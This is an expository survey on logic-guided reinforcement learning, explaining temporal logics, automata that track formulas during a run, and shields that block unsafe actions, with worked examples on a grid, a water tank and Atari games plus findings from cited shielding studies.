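# Logic-guided reinforcement learning for safe exploration, failure diagnosis and sample-efficient adaptation

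## Reinforcement learning, temporal logic and how a formula is tracked during a run

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to act by trying actions in an environment and receiving numerical rewards for the results. Logic-guided reinforcement learning adds a formal statement of what the agent must achieve or must never do. Researchers usually write this statement in temporal logic, a family of languages for requirements that extend over time, such as "never enter the conference room while it is occupied" or "return to the charger every ten minutes".

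Amir Pnueli proposed linear temporal logic in 1977 to specify how concurrent programs must behave. It has since appealed to people who train agents because the alternatives have practical drawbacks. Reward functions and demonstrations carry no guarantees, as Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) argue in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, and they are a clumsy way to describe a task with several stages.

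### The learning loop

At each time step the agent observes the state of the environment and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward. The standard model of this loop is the Markov decision process (MDP). *Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, 2026) defines an MDP by five parts: a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, which maps each state to an action or to a probability distribution over actions.

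The agent tries to maximise its expected return, where the return is the sum of rewards over a run. If runs can go on forever, later rewards must be discounted to keep the sum finite, so the return becomes r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, with γ below 1. Discounting is optional when every run stops at a fixed horizon, and *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (Bacchiani, 2026) sets γ to 1.

Suppose a grid has two rows and three columns. The top row holds the start, a hole and the goal, in that order, and the bottom row is empty. The agent moves one cell at a time. Reaching the goal ends the run, but falling into the hole does not. The designer gives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and nothing otherwise, with γ = 0.9. The straight route through the hole reaches the goal on the second move, for a return of 0.9. The detour along the bottom row reaches it on the fourth, for a return of 0.9³, or 0.729. An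 agent that maximises return will go through the hole. A penalty of more than 0.171 for entering the hole prevents this, but that figure holds only for this grid and discount factor.

The agent starts without knowing the transition probabilities or the rewards. In Q-learning, a common method for small problems, it keeps a table with an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. After each move, it shifts the entry towards the reward it received plus the discounted estimate for the best action in the next state. To learn about untried actions, the agent typically explores ε-greedily, taking the action with the highest estimate with probability 1 − ε and a uniformly random one otherwise.

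The table contains nothing about the hole until the agent has fallen in. Even once the estimates favour the detour, an ε of 0.1 and four possible directions leave a 2.5% chance of stepping into the hole on every visit to the start, or about 25 falls in a thousand visits. Lowering ε over time reduces the later falls but not the early ones. A fall in a simulator only requires a reset, but a fall on a physical robot may destroy it. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints* (Yüksel, Buyukkocak and Aksaray, 2026) attributes the limited deployment on real systems to safety and operational constraints. Safe exploration means keeping the agent out of forbidden states during training, which is a stronger requirement than ending up with a safe policy.

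A related concern is sample efficiency, which is how little interaction an agent needs to reach a given performance. Ding says an agent that draws on the broad prior knowledge in large pretrained models can explore more sensibly than one that learns from scratch, but warns that the benefit depends on how accurate the learned model of the world is. A formula is a much narrower kind of prior knowledge, and someone has to write it by hand, but its meaning is precise.

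### What the formulas say

Linear temporal logic (LTL) builds formulas from atomic propositions, which are statements that are true or false in a state. A labelling function maps each environment state to the set of propositions true in it. In the grid, the hole cell has the label {hole}, the goal cell has {goal}, and the other four have the empty label. *Temporal Logic Guided Universal Task Representations* describes the labelling function as a set of event detectors, which is a useful way to picture it on a robot. Only the labels connect the formula to the environment, so if a detector misses the hole, the formula is evaluated as if the hole were not there.

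Formulas combine propositions with "not", "and", "or" and "implies", plus four temporal operators:

- X p (next): p holds at the next position of the run.
- F p (eventually): p holds now or at some later position.
- G p (always): p holds now and at every later position.
- p U q (until): q holds now or at some later position, and p holds at every position before that.

*PlatoLTL* (2026) uses the until operator to define two of the others, with F p short for "true U p" and G p short for "not F not p". The operators also nest. Manganaris and colleagues give the example of a robot in an office building that must visit two offices infinitely often, never enter the conference room while it is busy, and see the break room at least once. "Infinitely often" is written GF, which means that at every point of the run, another visit still lies ahead.

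LTL describes infinite runs, whereas training episodes end. LTLf keeps the same syntax but interprets it over finite runs. De Giacomo and Vardi, in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, show that this completely changes the meaning of some formulas. X p is false at the last position, because no next position exists. GF p and FG p both mean only that p holds at the last position, whereas on an infinite run FG p means that p eventually holds for good. Read as LTLf, the office patrol would therefore require the robot to be in both offices at the final step, which is impossible. Conditional formulas keep more of their meaning. For example, G(request → F grant) still means that a grant follows every request before the run ends.

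### Safety and liveness

*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) formally distinguishes safety properties from liveness properties. A property is a safety property if every infinite run that violates it has a finite prefix that no continuation can repair. "Never fall into the hole" (G not hole) is a safety property because no continuation can undo a fall. A property is a liveness property if every finite prefix has some continuation that satisfies it. "Eventually reach the goal" (F goal) is a liveness property because a visit to the goal can follow any finite prefix. The paper also proves that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "p until q" (p U q) combines the safety requirement that p must not fail before q occurs with the liveness requirement that q does occur.

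A run in progress can confirm a formula as well as refute it. Following Kupferman and Vardi, *The Infinite, in Finite Time* calls the beginning of a run a "bad prefix" if no continuation satisfies the formula, and a "good prefix" if every continuation does. G not hole has bad prefixes but no good ones. F goal has good prefixes, which are those that contain the goal, but no bad ones. GF goal has neither, so no finite part of a run can show whether it holds.

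These definitions range over all conceivable sequences of labels, including those the environment cannot produce. If a door locks behind the agent and the goal is on the other side, the agent can no longer satisfy F goal, even though no bad prefix has occurred. Adding a deadline also turns reaching the goal into a safety property, because ten steps without the goal refute "reach the goal within ten steps". For this reason, De Giacomo and Vardi call the word "liveness" not fully appropriate for finite runs, where every F formula is decided by the last step.

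### Running a formula alongside the environment

To evaluate a formula step by step, one translates it into an automaton, a finite-state machine that reads a run's labels in order. Every LTLf formula has an equivalent deterministic finite automaton, as *Optimal Control of Logically Constrained Partially Observable and Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes* (2023) describes. The run satisfies the formula exactly when this automaton ends in an accepting state.

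An automaton with three states can track "F goal and G not hole". It starts in *pending* and stays there on an empty label. A label that contains goal but not hole moves it to *done*, the only accepting state, where it stays unless a later label contains hole. A label that contains hole moves it from either state to *trap*, which it cannot leave. *Temporal Logic Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Control Barrier Functions* (2019) adds such trap states explicitly because its basic automaton definition cannot represent a violation.

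The detour through the grid takes four steps and produces five labels, counting the label of the start:

| Position | Cell | Label | Automaton state after reading the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | start | empty | pending |
| 1 | bottom left | empty | pending |
| 2 | bottom middle | empty | pending |
| 3 | bottom right | empty | pending |
| 4 | goal | {goal} | done |

The run ends in *done*, so it satisfies the formula. The straight route produces an empty label, then {hole}, then {goal}. The automaton goes from *pending* to *trap* and stays there, so the run fails even though it reaches the goal. A run that stops at position 3 also fails, but it ends in *pending* because the agent ran out of time without breaking a prohibition.

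Bacchiani gets the same information by progression, which rewrites the formula after each label so that only the unfulfilled part remains. An empty label leaves "F goal and G not hole" unchanged, {goal} reduces it to "G not hole", and {hole} reduces it to "false". These three formulas correspond to *pending*, *done* and *trap*.

The product combines the automaton with the MDP. Its states are pairs of an environment state and an automaton state, so the grid's six cells and the automaton's three states give 18 pairs. Only 11 can occur: the four unlabelled cells with *pending*, the goal with *done*, and all six cells with *trap*. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) defines the product's initial state as the pair of the two initial states, and a pair as accepting if its automaton state is accepting.

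When the agent acts, the environment transitions at random and the automaton then updates deterministically. Suppose the floor is slippery, and a move right from the bottom middle cell succeeds with probability 0.8 but slides the agent up into the hole with probability 0.2. From (bottom middle, pending), the product moves to (bottom right, pending) with probability 0.8 and to (hole, trap) with probability 0.2. The automaton has to read the label of the cell where the agent lands, a convention that Bacchiani stresses for stochastic environments. If it read the label of the cell the agent was leaving, it would record the fall one step late and would miss a fall on the last step.

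The product restores the Markov assumption. In the office patrol, a robot in the corridor should turn towards the office it did not visit last, which it can identify from the automaton state but not from its position alone. A policy over pairs of environment and automaton states can therefore follow the formula without any further memory, although the state space grows with the number of automaton states.

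Infinite runs have no last state, so they need a different acceptance rule. A Büchi automaton accepts a run if the run visits an accepting state infinitely often. Much of the reinforcement learning literature uses a variant, the limit-deterministic Büchi automaton, and builds the product in the same way.

### Measuring by how much

An automaton gives only a yes or no answer, but for a robot that must keep its distance from people, the margin also matters. Signal temporal logic (STL) replaces true-or-false propositions with inequalities over real-valued signals, such as distance > 2, and attaches time intervals to the operators. STL therefore suits requirements such as periodic recharging or reaching a region by a deadline, which Yüksel and colleagues say real systems need beyond plain safety.

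STL also assigns each run a number, the robustness. *Stratifying Reinforcement Learning with Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) defines it recursively. For an inequality "value above threshold", robustness is the value minus the threshold. "Not" flips the sign, "and" takes the minimum, and "or" takes the maximum. "Always" therefore takes the minimum over its time interval, and "eventually" takes the maximum.

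On a run with distances 5, 3 and 2.5, the formula G(distance > 2) has margins of 3, 1 and 0.5, so its robustness is min(3, 1, 0.5) = 0.5. The run satisfies the formula and is never less than 0.5 from the limit. If the last distance were 1.5, the robustness would be −0.5. A positive value implies that the run satisfies the formula and a negative value that it violates it, while at exactly zero the answer depends on whether the inequality is strict. Robustness is also measured in the units of the signals. If a formula joins a distance limit to a speed limit with "and", the minimum compares metres with metres per second, and the result depends on how the designer scaled them.

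Robustness depends on the whole run, which is a problem when it is used as the agent's reward. If the distance in the example now rises to 10, the robustness stays at 0.5 because of the earlier close pass at 2.5. Without that pass, it would be 1 in the same current state. For this reason, *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) rejects the scores as step-by-step rewards for long tasks and uses them only for evaluation and comparison.

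### Where a formula enters learning

A formula that runs alongside the environment can serve a learner in four ways:

- As an action filter, or shield, it removes or replaces actions that would break a safety specification.
- As a reward, for instance through an automaton known as a reward machine, it pays the agent for progress through the task or for completing it.
- As a monitor, it records whether and where a run broke a requirement, without changing what the agent optimises.
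- As an instruction, it becomes an input to the policy, so that one trained agent can carry out many different formulas, which is the aim of *PlatoLTL* and of *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions* (2026).

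## Shields that block unsafe actions during learning

A shield keeps an agent out of forbidden states while it learns by intervening before the environment executes an unsafe action. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard construction, which computes the shield before training from a safety specification and a coarse model of the environment. The computation doesn't use rewards, so the same shield works for any task in that environment.

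### From a formula to a game

Their running example is a hot water tank that holds 100 litres. Once a second, the agent sets the inflow valve to open or closed. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres a second. Between 0 and 1 litres a second flow out, depending on how much people use. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and each valve setting has to last at least three seconds to limit wear. A heater keeps the water warm, and its energy use depends on the water level in a way the agent has to discover. The agent learns to save energy, while the shield enforces the limits on water level and valve switching.

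The specification joins four LTL formulas with "and":

- G(level > 0)
- G(level < 100)
- G((open and X close) implies (XX close and XXX close))
- G((close and X open) implies (XX open and XXX open))

The third formula means that if the valve closes after being open, it stays closed for two more steps. The fourth is the same rule with open and closed swapped.

The first step is to translate the specification into a safety automaton, a deterministic automaton whose runs satisfy the specification as long as they never reach an error state. It reads the agent's action along with the label of the environment state, because two of the four formulas refer to the agent's actions. Besides the error state, the tank's automaton has six states, which record whether the valve is open or closed and whether it has been that way for one second, two seconds, or three or more.

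The second step is to write an abstraction of the environment, another automaton that describes how the labels can change after each action. The abstraction must be conservative, meaning that it allows everything the real environment can do, though it may also allow things that never happen. For the tank, it has 100 states, one for each whole litre. With the valve open, the level can stay the same or rise by one or two litres, and with the valve closed, it can stay the same or fall by one. The abstraction leaves out the heater because it has no bearing on safety, and omissions like this are why an abstraction can be small and finite even when the full MDP is enormous.

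Pairing the two automata gives 6 × 100 = 600 states. Alshiekh and colleagues add one error state for all violations of the specification and one "paradise" state for all behaviour that the abstraction rules out, for a total of 602. They then define a two-player game on these states, in which the environment picks the next observation and the system picks the next action. The system wins if the play never reaches the error state. The game contains no probabilities, so an unlikely move by the environment counts as much as a likely one.

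The third step is to find the winning region, the set of states from which the system player can avoid the error state forever, whatever the environment player does. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a review by Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), describes the usual algorithm, which works backwards. It first marks the unsafe states as dangerous. It then marks every state where, whichever action the system player takes, the environment player can move to a dangerous state, and repeats this until it finds no more. The remaining states are the winning region. The running time grows linearly with the size of the game.

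In each state, the shield then allows only the actions that are certain to lead to another state in the winning region.

### Why the shield has to plan ahead

The game is needed because an action can lead to a safe next state and still leave the agent without a safe action later. Suppose the valve has been closed for a while and the tank holds 95 litres. If the agent opens the valve, the level one second later is at most 97, so a filter that checks only the next state allows the action. But the valve must then stay open for two more seconds. If the inflow is 2 litres a second and nobody uses any water, the level reaches 99 after the first of these and would reach 101 after the second. At 99 litres, leaving the valve open risks an overflow, and closing it cuts the required three-second period short.

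The backward algorithm finds this trap by starting from the overflow. The highest permitted level is 99 litres, and every second for which the valve must stay open can add 2 litres:

| Valve | Time it must still stay open | Highest level from which the agent can avoid an overflow |
|---|---|---|
| Open for three seconds or more | none | 99 litres |
| Open for two seconds | one second | 97 litres |
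| Open for one second | two seconds | 95 litres |
| About to open | three seconds | 93 litres |

The shield therefore forbids opening the valve above level 93. From 93, the level rises to 99 in the worst case. Near the bottom of the tank, closing the valve can lose 3 litres before the agent may open it again, so the shield lets the agent close it only at 4 litres or more.

Whether an action is safe depends on the valve's recent history as well as the water level. At 95 litres, a valve that has been open for three seconds may stay open for another second, because the level can reach at most 97 and the agent can then close it. A closed valve must stay closed at the same level. The shield needs the automaton state to distinguish these cases, so Alshiekh and colleagues solve the game on the product.

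### Before or after the agent's choice

A shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action. A pre-shield, which Alshiekh and colleagues call preemptive, gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-shield, which they call post-posed, lets the agent choose any action and replaces that action if it is unsafe.

For the agent, a pre-shield amounts to an MDP without the unsafe actions. Learning is straightforward if the algorithm can handle a list of actions that changes from step to step. According to Könighofer and colleagues, several algorithms have masked versions that can do this, including proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and deep Q-learning, two of the most common in deep reinforcement learning. A pre-shield can be hard to add to an algorithm that has no masked version.

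A post-shield works with any algorithm, even with a fixed policy that has finished training. The difficulty is assigning credit. Suppose the agent proposes to open the valve at 95 litres, the shield keeps it closed, and the environment returns a reward of −1 for the energy used in that second. The agent uses this reward to update its estimate for "close", the action the environment executed. What to do about "open" is less obvious, and Alshiekh and colleagues discuss two options.

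The agent can record a punishment for the rejected action, say −10. It then learns that opening the valve at this level is bad, without the tank ever overflowing. If it instead gives the rejected action the same −1 as "close", the two actions look equally good at 95 litres, since both have the same effect while the shield is running. The final policy may well choose "open".

Both options require the shield to stay on after training. The second gives the agent no reason to avoid unsafe actions. The first makes them less attractive by punishing them, but Alshiekh and colleagues point out that this doesn't guarantee the final policy will avoid them. Removing a pre-shield is no safer, because the agent has never tried the forbidden actions and its estimates of their value aren't based on experience.

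A post-shield can also interfere with exploration if it always substitutes the same arbitrary safe action, because the agent then has little influence over which actions are executed near the safety boundary. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore let the agent submit a ranking of actions. The shield executes the first safe action in the ranking and substitutes its own only if none is safe. The agent can update its estimates for all the rejected actions at once, so if it ranks three actions and all are unsafe, one step produces four updates, including the one for the executed action.

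### What the proofs require

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shields are correct and interfere as little as possible, and they argue that learning still converges. These claims rest on different assumptions.

The shield's correctness follows from the definition of the winning region. The run starts in a winning state, and from any winning state, for any observation that the abstraction allows, at least one action leads to another winning state. As long as the environment behaves as the abstraction allows, the shield therefore always has such an action available, and the run can't reach the specification's error state. This argument doesn't depend on the learning algorithm, so it applies to an untrained neural network as much as to a finished policy, which makes shields suitable for safe exploration.

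The proof assumes that the abstraction is conservative and that the labels are correct. Könighofer and colleagues note that a shield can't ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly. The starting state must also be in the winning region. If it isn't, no shield exists, and the practical solution is to relax the safety requirement.

Minimal interference means that the shield blocks an action only when it has to. If the shield blocks an action, the environment player has a strategy that forces a violation after that action, and because the specification is a safety property, the violation comes after finitely many steps. The real environment could be an MDP that gives every move allowed by the abstraction a positive probability, since such an MDP fits the abstraction and everything observed so far. In that MDP, the blocked action creates a non-zero chance of a violation, no matter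 how the agent behaves afterwards. A shield that must be correct for every environment covered by the abstraction therefore has to block the action.

The shield can thus block safe actions when the abstraction allows behaviour that never occurs in the real environment. If the tank's real inflow never exceeds 1.5 litres a second, opening the valve at 94 litres is safe, since the level rises to 98.5 at most. The shield still blocks this action because the abstraction allows inflows of up to 2 litres a second.

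Ignoring probabilities can be an even bigger problem. In the earlier grid with the slippery floor, the only way around the hole is the bottom row, where a move right can slide the agent up into the hole. A shield with an absolute guarantee blocks that move, so the agent can't reach the goal. The shield would do this even if the agent slipped only one time in a million. Shields that tolerate a small probability of harm avoid this problem but give a weaker guarantee.

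The convergence argument treats the shield and the environment as one MDP, whose states pair an environment state with a shield state. Any algorithm that converges on ordinary MDPs also converges on this one, to the best policy that the shield permits. This requires the agent to observe the shield's state as well as the environment's. In the tank example, its observations must include how long the valve has held its setting. The environment state is enough if the specification only restricts individual states and the latest label also determines the state of the abstraction, because the shield then needs no memory. The rule for replacing actions must also stay the same over time, though it may be random if the probabilities are fixed.

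An agent doesn't need to know that it has a post-shield, which Alshiekh and colleagues count as an advantage. This holds for safety, but the convergence argument no longer applies if the shield has a memory that the agent can't see. The argument also doesn't help much with deep networks, which generally have no convergence guarantee for a shield to preserve.

A shield does not ensure that the agent reaches its goal, because reaching a goal is a liveness property, but it can keep the goal reachable. Könighofer and colleagues give the example of a delivery drone whose shield prevents it from draining its battery before it arrives. They note that keeping the goal reachable is enough for the agent to reach it under further assumptions, for instance that the agent explores ε-greedily and so eventually tries the actions that lead to the goal.

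### When the environment departs from the abstraction

Suppose a pressure surge pushes 3 litres a second into the tank. The agent opens the valve at 93 litres, which the shield allows, and a second later the level is 96. The abstraction doesn't allow for this, so the game moves to the paradise state. Alshiekh and colleagues count this state as won for the system player, reasoning that the shield only has to be correct in environments that conform to the abstraction. This definition makes sense, since otherwise no shield could be correct. But every action from the paradise state leads back to it, so a shield that follows the construction exactly will now allow every action, even though the tank has stopped behaving as the abstraction predicts.

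*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* recommends defining a fallback for states outside the winning region, such as braking, landing or taking the least risky action available. For the tank, a sensible fallback would be to close the valve at once, despite the extra wear. A fallback may limit the damage but doesn't restore the safety guarantee. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) formalizes the requirement by defining a "compatible" environment as one whose transitions all fit the shield's model. Its safety guarantee covers only compatible environments.

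Recent experiments illustrate how badly a shield can perform once its assumptions fail. Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, wrote their specifications in GR(1), a fragment of LTL that separates assumptions about the environment from guarantees about the system. In one example, a mine pump must run after high water, to prevent flooding, and must stop after methane appears, to prevent an explosion. The specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, no setting of the pump satisfies both requirements.

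They trained deep Q-learning agents in a simulated mine where the assumption held, then tested them in one where it didn't. An ordinary shield enforced both requirements, but allowed any action when no action satisfied both. Agents with this shield met the specification in every training episode but in none of the test episodes, averaged over ten random seeds.

The second example was Seaquest, an Atari game in which the player steers a submarine with limited oxygen. The shield was designed for oxygen to fall by one unit per step, but in the test it fell twice as fast once it reached a certain level. Again, agents with the ordinary shield succeeded throughout training but failed throughout the test.

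Georgescu and colleagues propose repairing the shield while it is running. When a monitor detects an event that contradicts the assumptions, the agent pauses, and a logic-based learning program weakens the assumptions until they fit what has happened. If no controller can meet the guarantees under the weaker assumptions, the program weakens the guarantees too. In the mine, the repaired specification requires pumping after high water only when there is no methane. In Seaquest, the repair keeps the rule that the submarine must never run out of oxygen but drops the requirement to reach some of the divers. With repair, the agents succeeded in every test episode in both environments.

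"Succeeded" here means they met the repaired guarantees, which are weaker than the original ones, though the ordinary shields failed even these. In Seaquest, a fixed shield computed in advance from the repaired specification also had a perfect success rate, so the advantage of repair is that nobody has to know the correct model beforehand. The repaired shield's guarantee holds only under the new assumptions, so it offers no protection if those are violated too. Pausing the agent is easy in a simulator, but a real mine would keep filling with water in the meantime. Georgescu and colleagues acknowledge that the repair loop can become a computational bottleneck for large specifications or frequent repairs.

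One advantage of their method is that it exposes hidden assumptions. When they added the requirement that high water must always clear eventually, the synthesis program reported that no controller could guarantee this, since methane might never go away. They had to add the assumption that methane-free periods of at least two steps keep recurring. Someone writing the controller by hand might not have noticed that the design depended on this.

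### The first experiments

Alshiekh and colleagues tried their shields in four simulated environments in 2017:

- **Grid worlds.** In a 9 × 9 grid, a robot had to visit coloured regions in order without hitting walls or staying on a bomb for more than two consecutive steps. In a 15 × 9 grid, it also had to avoid a moving opponent. Synthesis took 2 seconds for the first shield and 0.6 for the second. Only agents without a shield ever had negative rewards, which stood for violations.
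- **Driving.** A car controlled by a deep Q-network had to circle a block without touching the walls. The shield received only the information which side of the car was within 60 pixels of a wall. The car never crashed with the shield, and without it was still crashing at the end of training.
- **Seaquest.** The submarine had to surface before its oxygen ran out, and was not allowed to surface with plenty of oxygen and no divers on board. The agent learned from screen images, while the shield read the relevant quantities directly from the emulator. The shield prevented all violations and left the agent's performance unchanged.
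- **The water tank.** Agents found an optimal policy with and without the shield, but found it much sooner with it.

The absence of violations in the grid worlds mainly confirms that the program works, because the abstractions there were exact and the proof already rules violations out. The driving result is better evidence of how shielding performs in practice, because that shield relied on a much coarser description of the environment. The Seaquest experiment shows that a shield can work without most of the agent's observations, but that shield read the true oxygen level from an emulator, which few real systems have.

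In the larger grid, only the agents that ranked three actions at a time and received no punishment for unsafe ones found the optimal path. Agents that were punished, or that proposed one action at a time, settled on a worse route. This result comes from one small environment, but it suggests that punishing rejected actions can worsen the learned policy even when the shield prevents every accident.

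In the 2018 conference version, Alshiekh and colleagues left out Seaquest and added a maze modelled on Pacman. Synthesizing the shield took less than 7 seconds, and the shielded agent cleared the maze from the first episode onward. Several of these results also show faster learning, but these few plots are not enough to establish whether logic reduces the experience an agent needs.

Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues extended the idea to more games in *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (2021). They wrote 42 safety properties for 31 Atari games and found that the best agents then available violated most of them. Their shield uses the emulator to look a limited number of steps ahead, so it needs no hand-written abstraction. It made the agents safer overall, but it can let an agent enter a state where a violation is already unavoidable if that violation lies beyond the search limit.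 Perfect simulators are also rarely available outside games.

### What the tools automate

Nine years after the first shields for reinforcement learning, researchers who train agents still rarely use them. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, attribute this to two practical obstacles. The only tool they know of that synthesises shields for probabilistic environments is their own program, Tempest, which runs from the command line and produces a lookup table. Most people who work on reinforcement learning write in Python and had to parse this table and connect it to their training code themselves. Users also have to model the environment in PRISM, a specialised language that few of them know.

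Their Python library TempestPy removes most of the first obstacle. The user supplies a PRISM model, a safety property and a risk threshold. Before training, the library computes the risk of every action in every state. An action's risk is the probability of reaching an unsafe state if the agent takes that action and then acts as safely as possible. The shield allows the actions whose risk is at or below the threshold. A threshold of zero allows only actions with no risk, as in the 2017 construction.

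During training, the shield runs as a wrapper around the environment, using Gymnasium, a common Python interface for reinforcement learning. A pre-shield wrapper gives the agent a mask of allowed actions. If no action meets the threshold, it allows those with the lowest risk. A post-shield wrapper calls a user-provided replacement function, which might brake or select the safe action with the highest estimated value.

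Pranger and Könighofer also extended Tempest to stochastic games, where some transitions are random and other players may act adversarially. Tempest could already compute shields for MDPs, but it had no sound algorithms for these games. An algorithm is sound if the risks it computes are reliable enough to support a formal guarantee.

Minigrid Safe, built to help with the modelling, extends a popular library of small grid worlds. It adds slippery tiles, controls that sometimes repeat an action, and other characters that follow a list of tasks such as patrolling or chasing the agent. A single function call translates any of these environments into a readable PRISM model. The model leaves out the other characters' task lists and lets them move adversarially, which makes it a conservative abstraction.

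They tested the whole process in two of these grids and averaged the results over five runs. In the first, the agent had to cross slippery tiles next to lava. With a shield at thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001, it violated the safety property only a few times and earned high rewards early on. Without a shield, it learned to reach the goal reasonably well but kept sliding into the lava throughout training. In the second grid, the agent had to avoid a patrolling adversary, and the threshold was zero. The shielded agent soon reached the goal reliably, while the unshielded one never learned to evade the adversary.

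These results barely test the hardest part of shielding, which is modelling the environment. Minigrid Safe generates the environment and the model from the same definition, so the two agree by construction. Anyone with a different environment has to build the model by hand, which means deciding which features matter for safety, writing the abstraction in PRISM and making sure it covers everything the environment can do. They also have to write a function that maps each observation to a state of the model. If observations are continuous, such as positions or speeds, the function has to divide them into discrete steps. A mistake in any of these tasks can void the guarantee without producing an error message.

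Another limitation is that Tempest stores every state individually, which Pranger and Könighofer say restricts it to small state spaces. They plan to add symbolic methods, which represent large sets of states compactly, and automatic translations for other libraries, including Isaac Lab for robotics.

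## Shields that permit a bounded probability of harm

A classical shield ignores probabilities, so a slippery floor was enough to cut the agent off from its goal in the earlier grid. In a random environment, such a shield can block almost every action, even far from the hazard. If a robot next to a pit might slip into it whatever it does, that cell is unsafe, and so is every cell where each action might lead to an unsafe cell. The backward search for the winning region can keep marking cells as unsafe until it reaches the starting state, in which case no shield exists. Even if it stops earlier, the remaining actions may be useless ones, such as standing still.

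*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) tests shielding in a 5 × 3 grid with slippery cells and a pit. An agent that pursued only reward had a 12.5% chance of reaching the pit. A zero-risk shield eliminated that risk but allowed only 2% of the agent's choices. If the designer could accept a 20% chance of falling, this agent would not need a shield, because its risk is already below that limit.

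One remedy is to replace "never reach a bad state" with "reach a bad state with probability at most 0.2", though this limit is much harder to enforce than a limit of zero.

### The δ-shield

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, proposed comparing each action with the safest one available. As in TempestPy, an action's risk assumes the safest possible behaviour afterwards. A δ-shield, with δ between 0 and 1, allows action a in state s if

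δ × risk(s, a) ≤ the lowest risk of any action in s.

The parameter δ sets how strict the shield is. With δ = 1, the shield allows only the safest actions, and with δ = 0 it allows all of them. With δ = 0.5, the agent may take an action up to twice as risky as the safest one. The safest action is always allowed, so the agent always has an action available, even in a state where all its options are bad. The designer can change δ during training without recomputing the risks, and Jansen and colleagues lower it temporarily when the agent stops making progress. They measure risk over a limited number of steps, ten in their experiments, partly because the probability of a violation over an infinite run is often 1.

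If the safest action has no risk, the right-hand side is zero, so any δ above 0 blocks every action with nonzero risk, and the δ-shield behaves exactly like a classical one. An additive version avoids this by limiting the difference between the two risks rather than their ratio.

A more serious problem is that permitted risks can add up. Heck and colleagues give an example with three states in a row. In the first state, a cautious action always leads to the second, while a risky action causes an accident with probability 0.1 and otherwise leads there too. The second state offers the same choice on the way to the third, where an accident has probability 0.1 whatever the agent does.

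Suppose the limit on the probability of an accident is 0.2. An agent that is cautious twice has an accident with probability 0.1. One risky action, in either state, raises this to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, still within the limit. Two risky actions raise it to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.19 = 0.271, which exceeds the limit. A δ-shield with δ = 0.5 allows both, because 0.5 × 0.19 is less than 0.1 each time. Each test calculates risk as if the agent will be cautious from then on, but the shield doesn't enforce this. A fixed cap on each action's risk, like the threshold in Pranger and Könighofer's library, has the same flaw, since a cap of 0.2 would also allow both actions.

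Jansen and colleagues acknowledged that a sequence of bad choices can violate the specification with high probability. They considered judging each action by the worst the agent could do afterwards, but noted that this might block too many actions, or even all of them.

### Why no shield can be both safe and fully permissive

In the three-state example, whether the second risky action is acceptable depends on what the agent did first, so a shield needs a record of the agent's choices. But even a complete record of the current run isn't enough.

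Ideally, a shield would be both safe and permissive. A safe shield keeps every agent within the limit, and a permissive one never interferes with a policy that already respects the limit. A classical shield has both properties when the limit is zero. Heck and colleagues prove that for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is an MDP for which no shield has both.

Their proof uses an environment with two branches and a limit of 0.5. From the start, the environment sends the agent left or right with equal probability. On either side, the agent can take a safe action or a risky one that leads straight to the bad state. Three policies matter:

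| Policy | Action on the left | Action on the right | Probability of reaching the bad state |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | risky | safe | 0.5 |
| B | safe | risky | 0.5 |
| C | risky | risky | 1 |

A and B respect the limit, but C, which combines the risky halves of both, always reaches the bad state. C proposes the same risky action as A if the agent goes left, and the same one as B if it goes right. A permissive shield has to allow both actions, so C runs unchanged. Blocking the risky action on one side would bring C within the limit, but would also interfere with A or B. Adding another random step before the two branches extends the argument to other limits.

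A limit on the probability of harm applies to the whole tree of possible runs, but a shield observes only one path through that tree. This mismatch doesn't matter when the limit is zero, because every path must then be safe on its own. Inspecting the agent's complete policy in advance would also solve the problem, but the shield would then no longer work with an arbitrary agent, such as one that is still learning.

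### Optimistic and pessimistic shields

A shield therefore needs an assumption about the branches it can't observe. Heck and colleagues define one shield based on the best case for those branches and another based on the worst case.

The optimistic shield keeps a running total of the extra risk the agent has taken on the current path. At each step, it adds

(probability of the path so far) × (risk of the agent's choice − lowest possible risk in this state).

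The budget is the limit minus the lowest possible risk at the start. If a choice would push the total over the budget, the shield allows only the safest actions. A choice can be a probability distribution over actions, and the shield receives the whole distribution rather than just the action the agent samples.

In the three-state example, the budget is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. The first risky action adds 0.19 − 0.1 = 0.09, so the shield allows it. The second would add another 0.9 × 0.09 = 0.081, so the shield blocks it. The optimistic shield detects the accumulated risk that the δ-shield misses, but it fails in the two-branch environment. The budget there is 0.5, and the risky action adds exactly 0.5 whether a run goes left or right. The shield allows the action on both branches, and policy C reaches the bad state with certainty.

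The optimistic shield never interferes with a policy that respects the limit, but it offers only weak safety. It ensures that the agent's choices on the current path match those of some policy within the limit, so the agent's actual policy may still exceed the limit.

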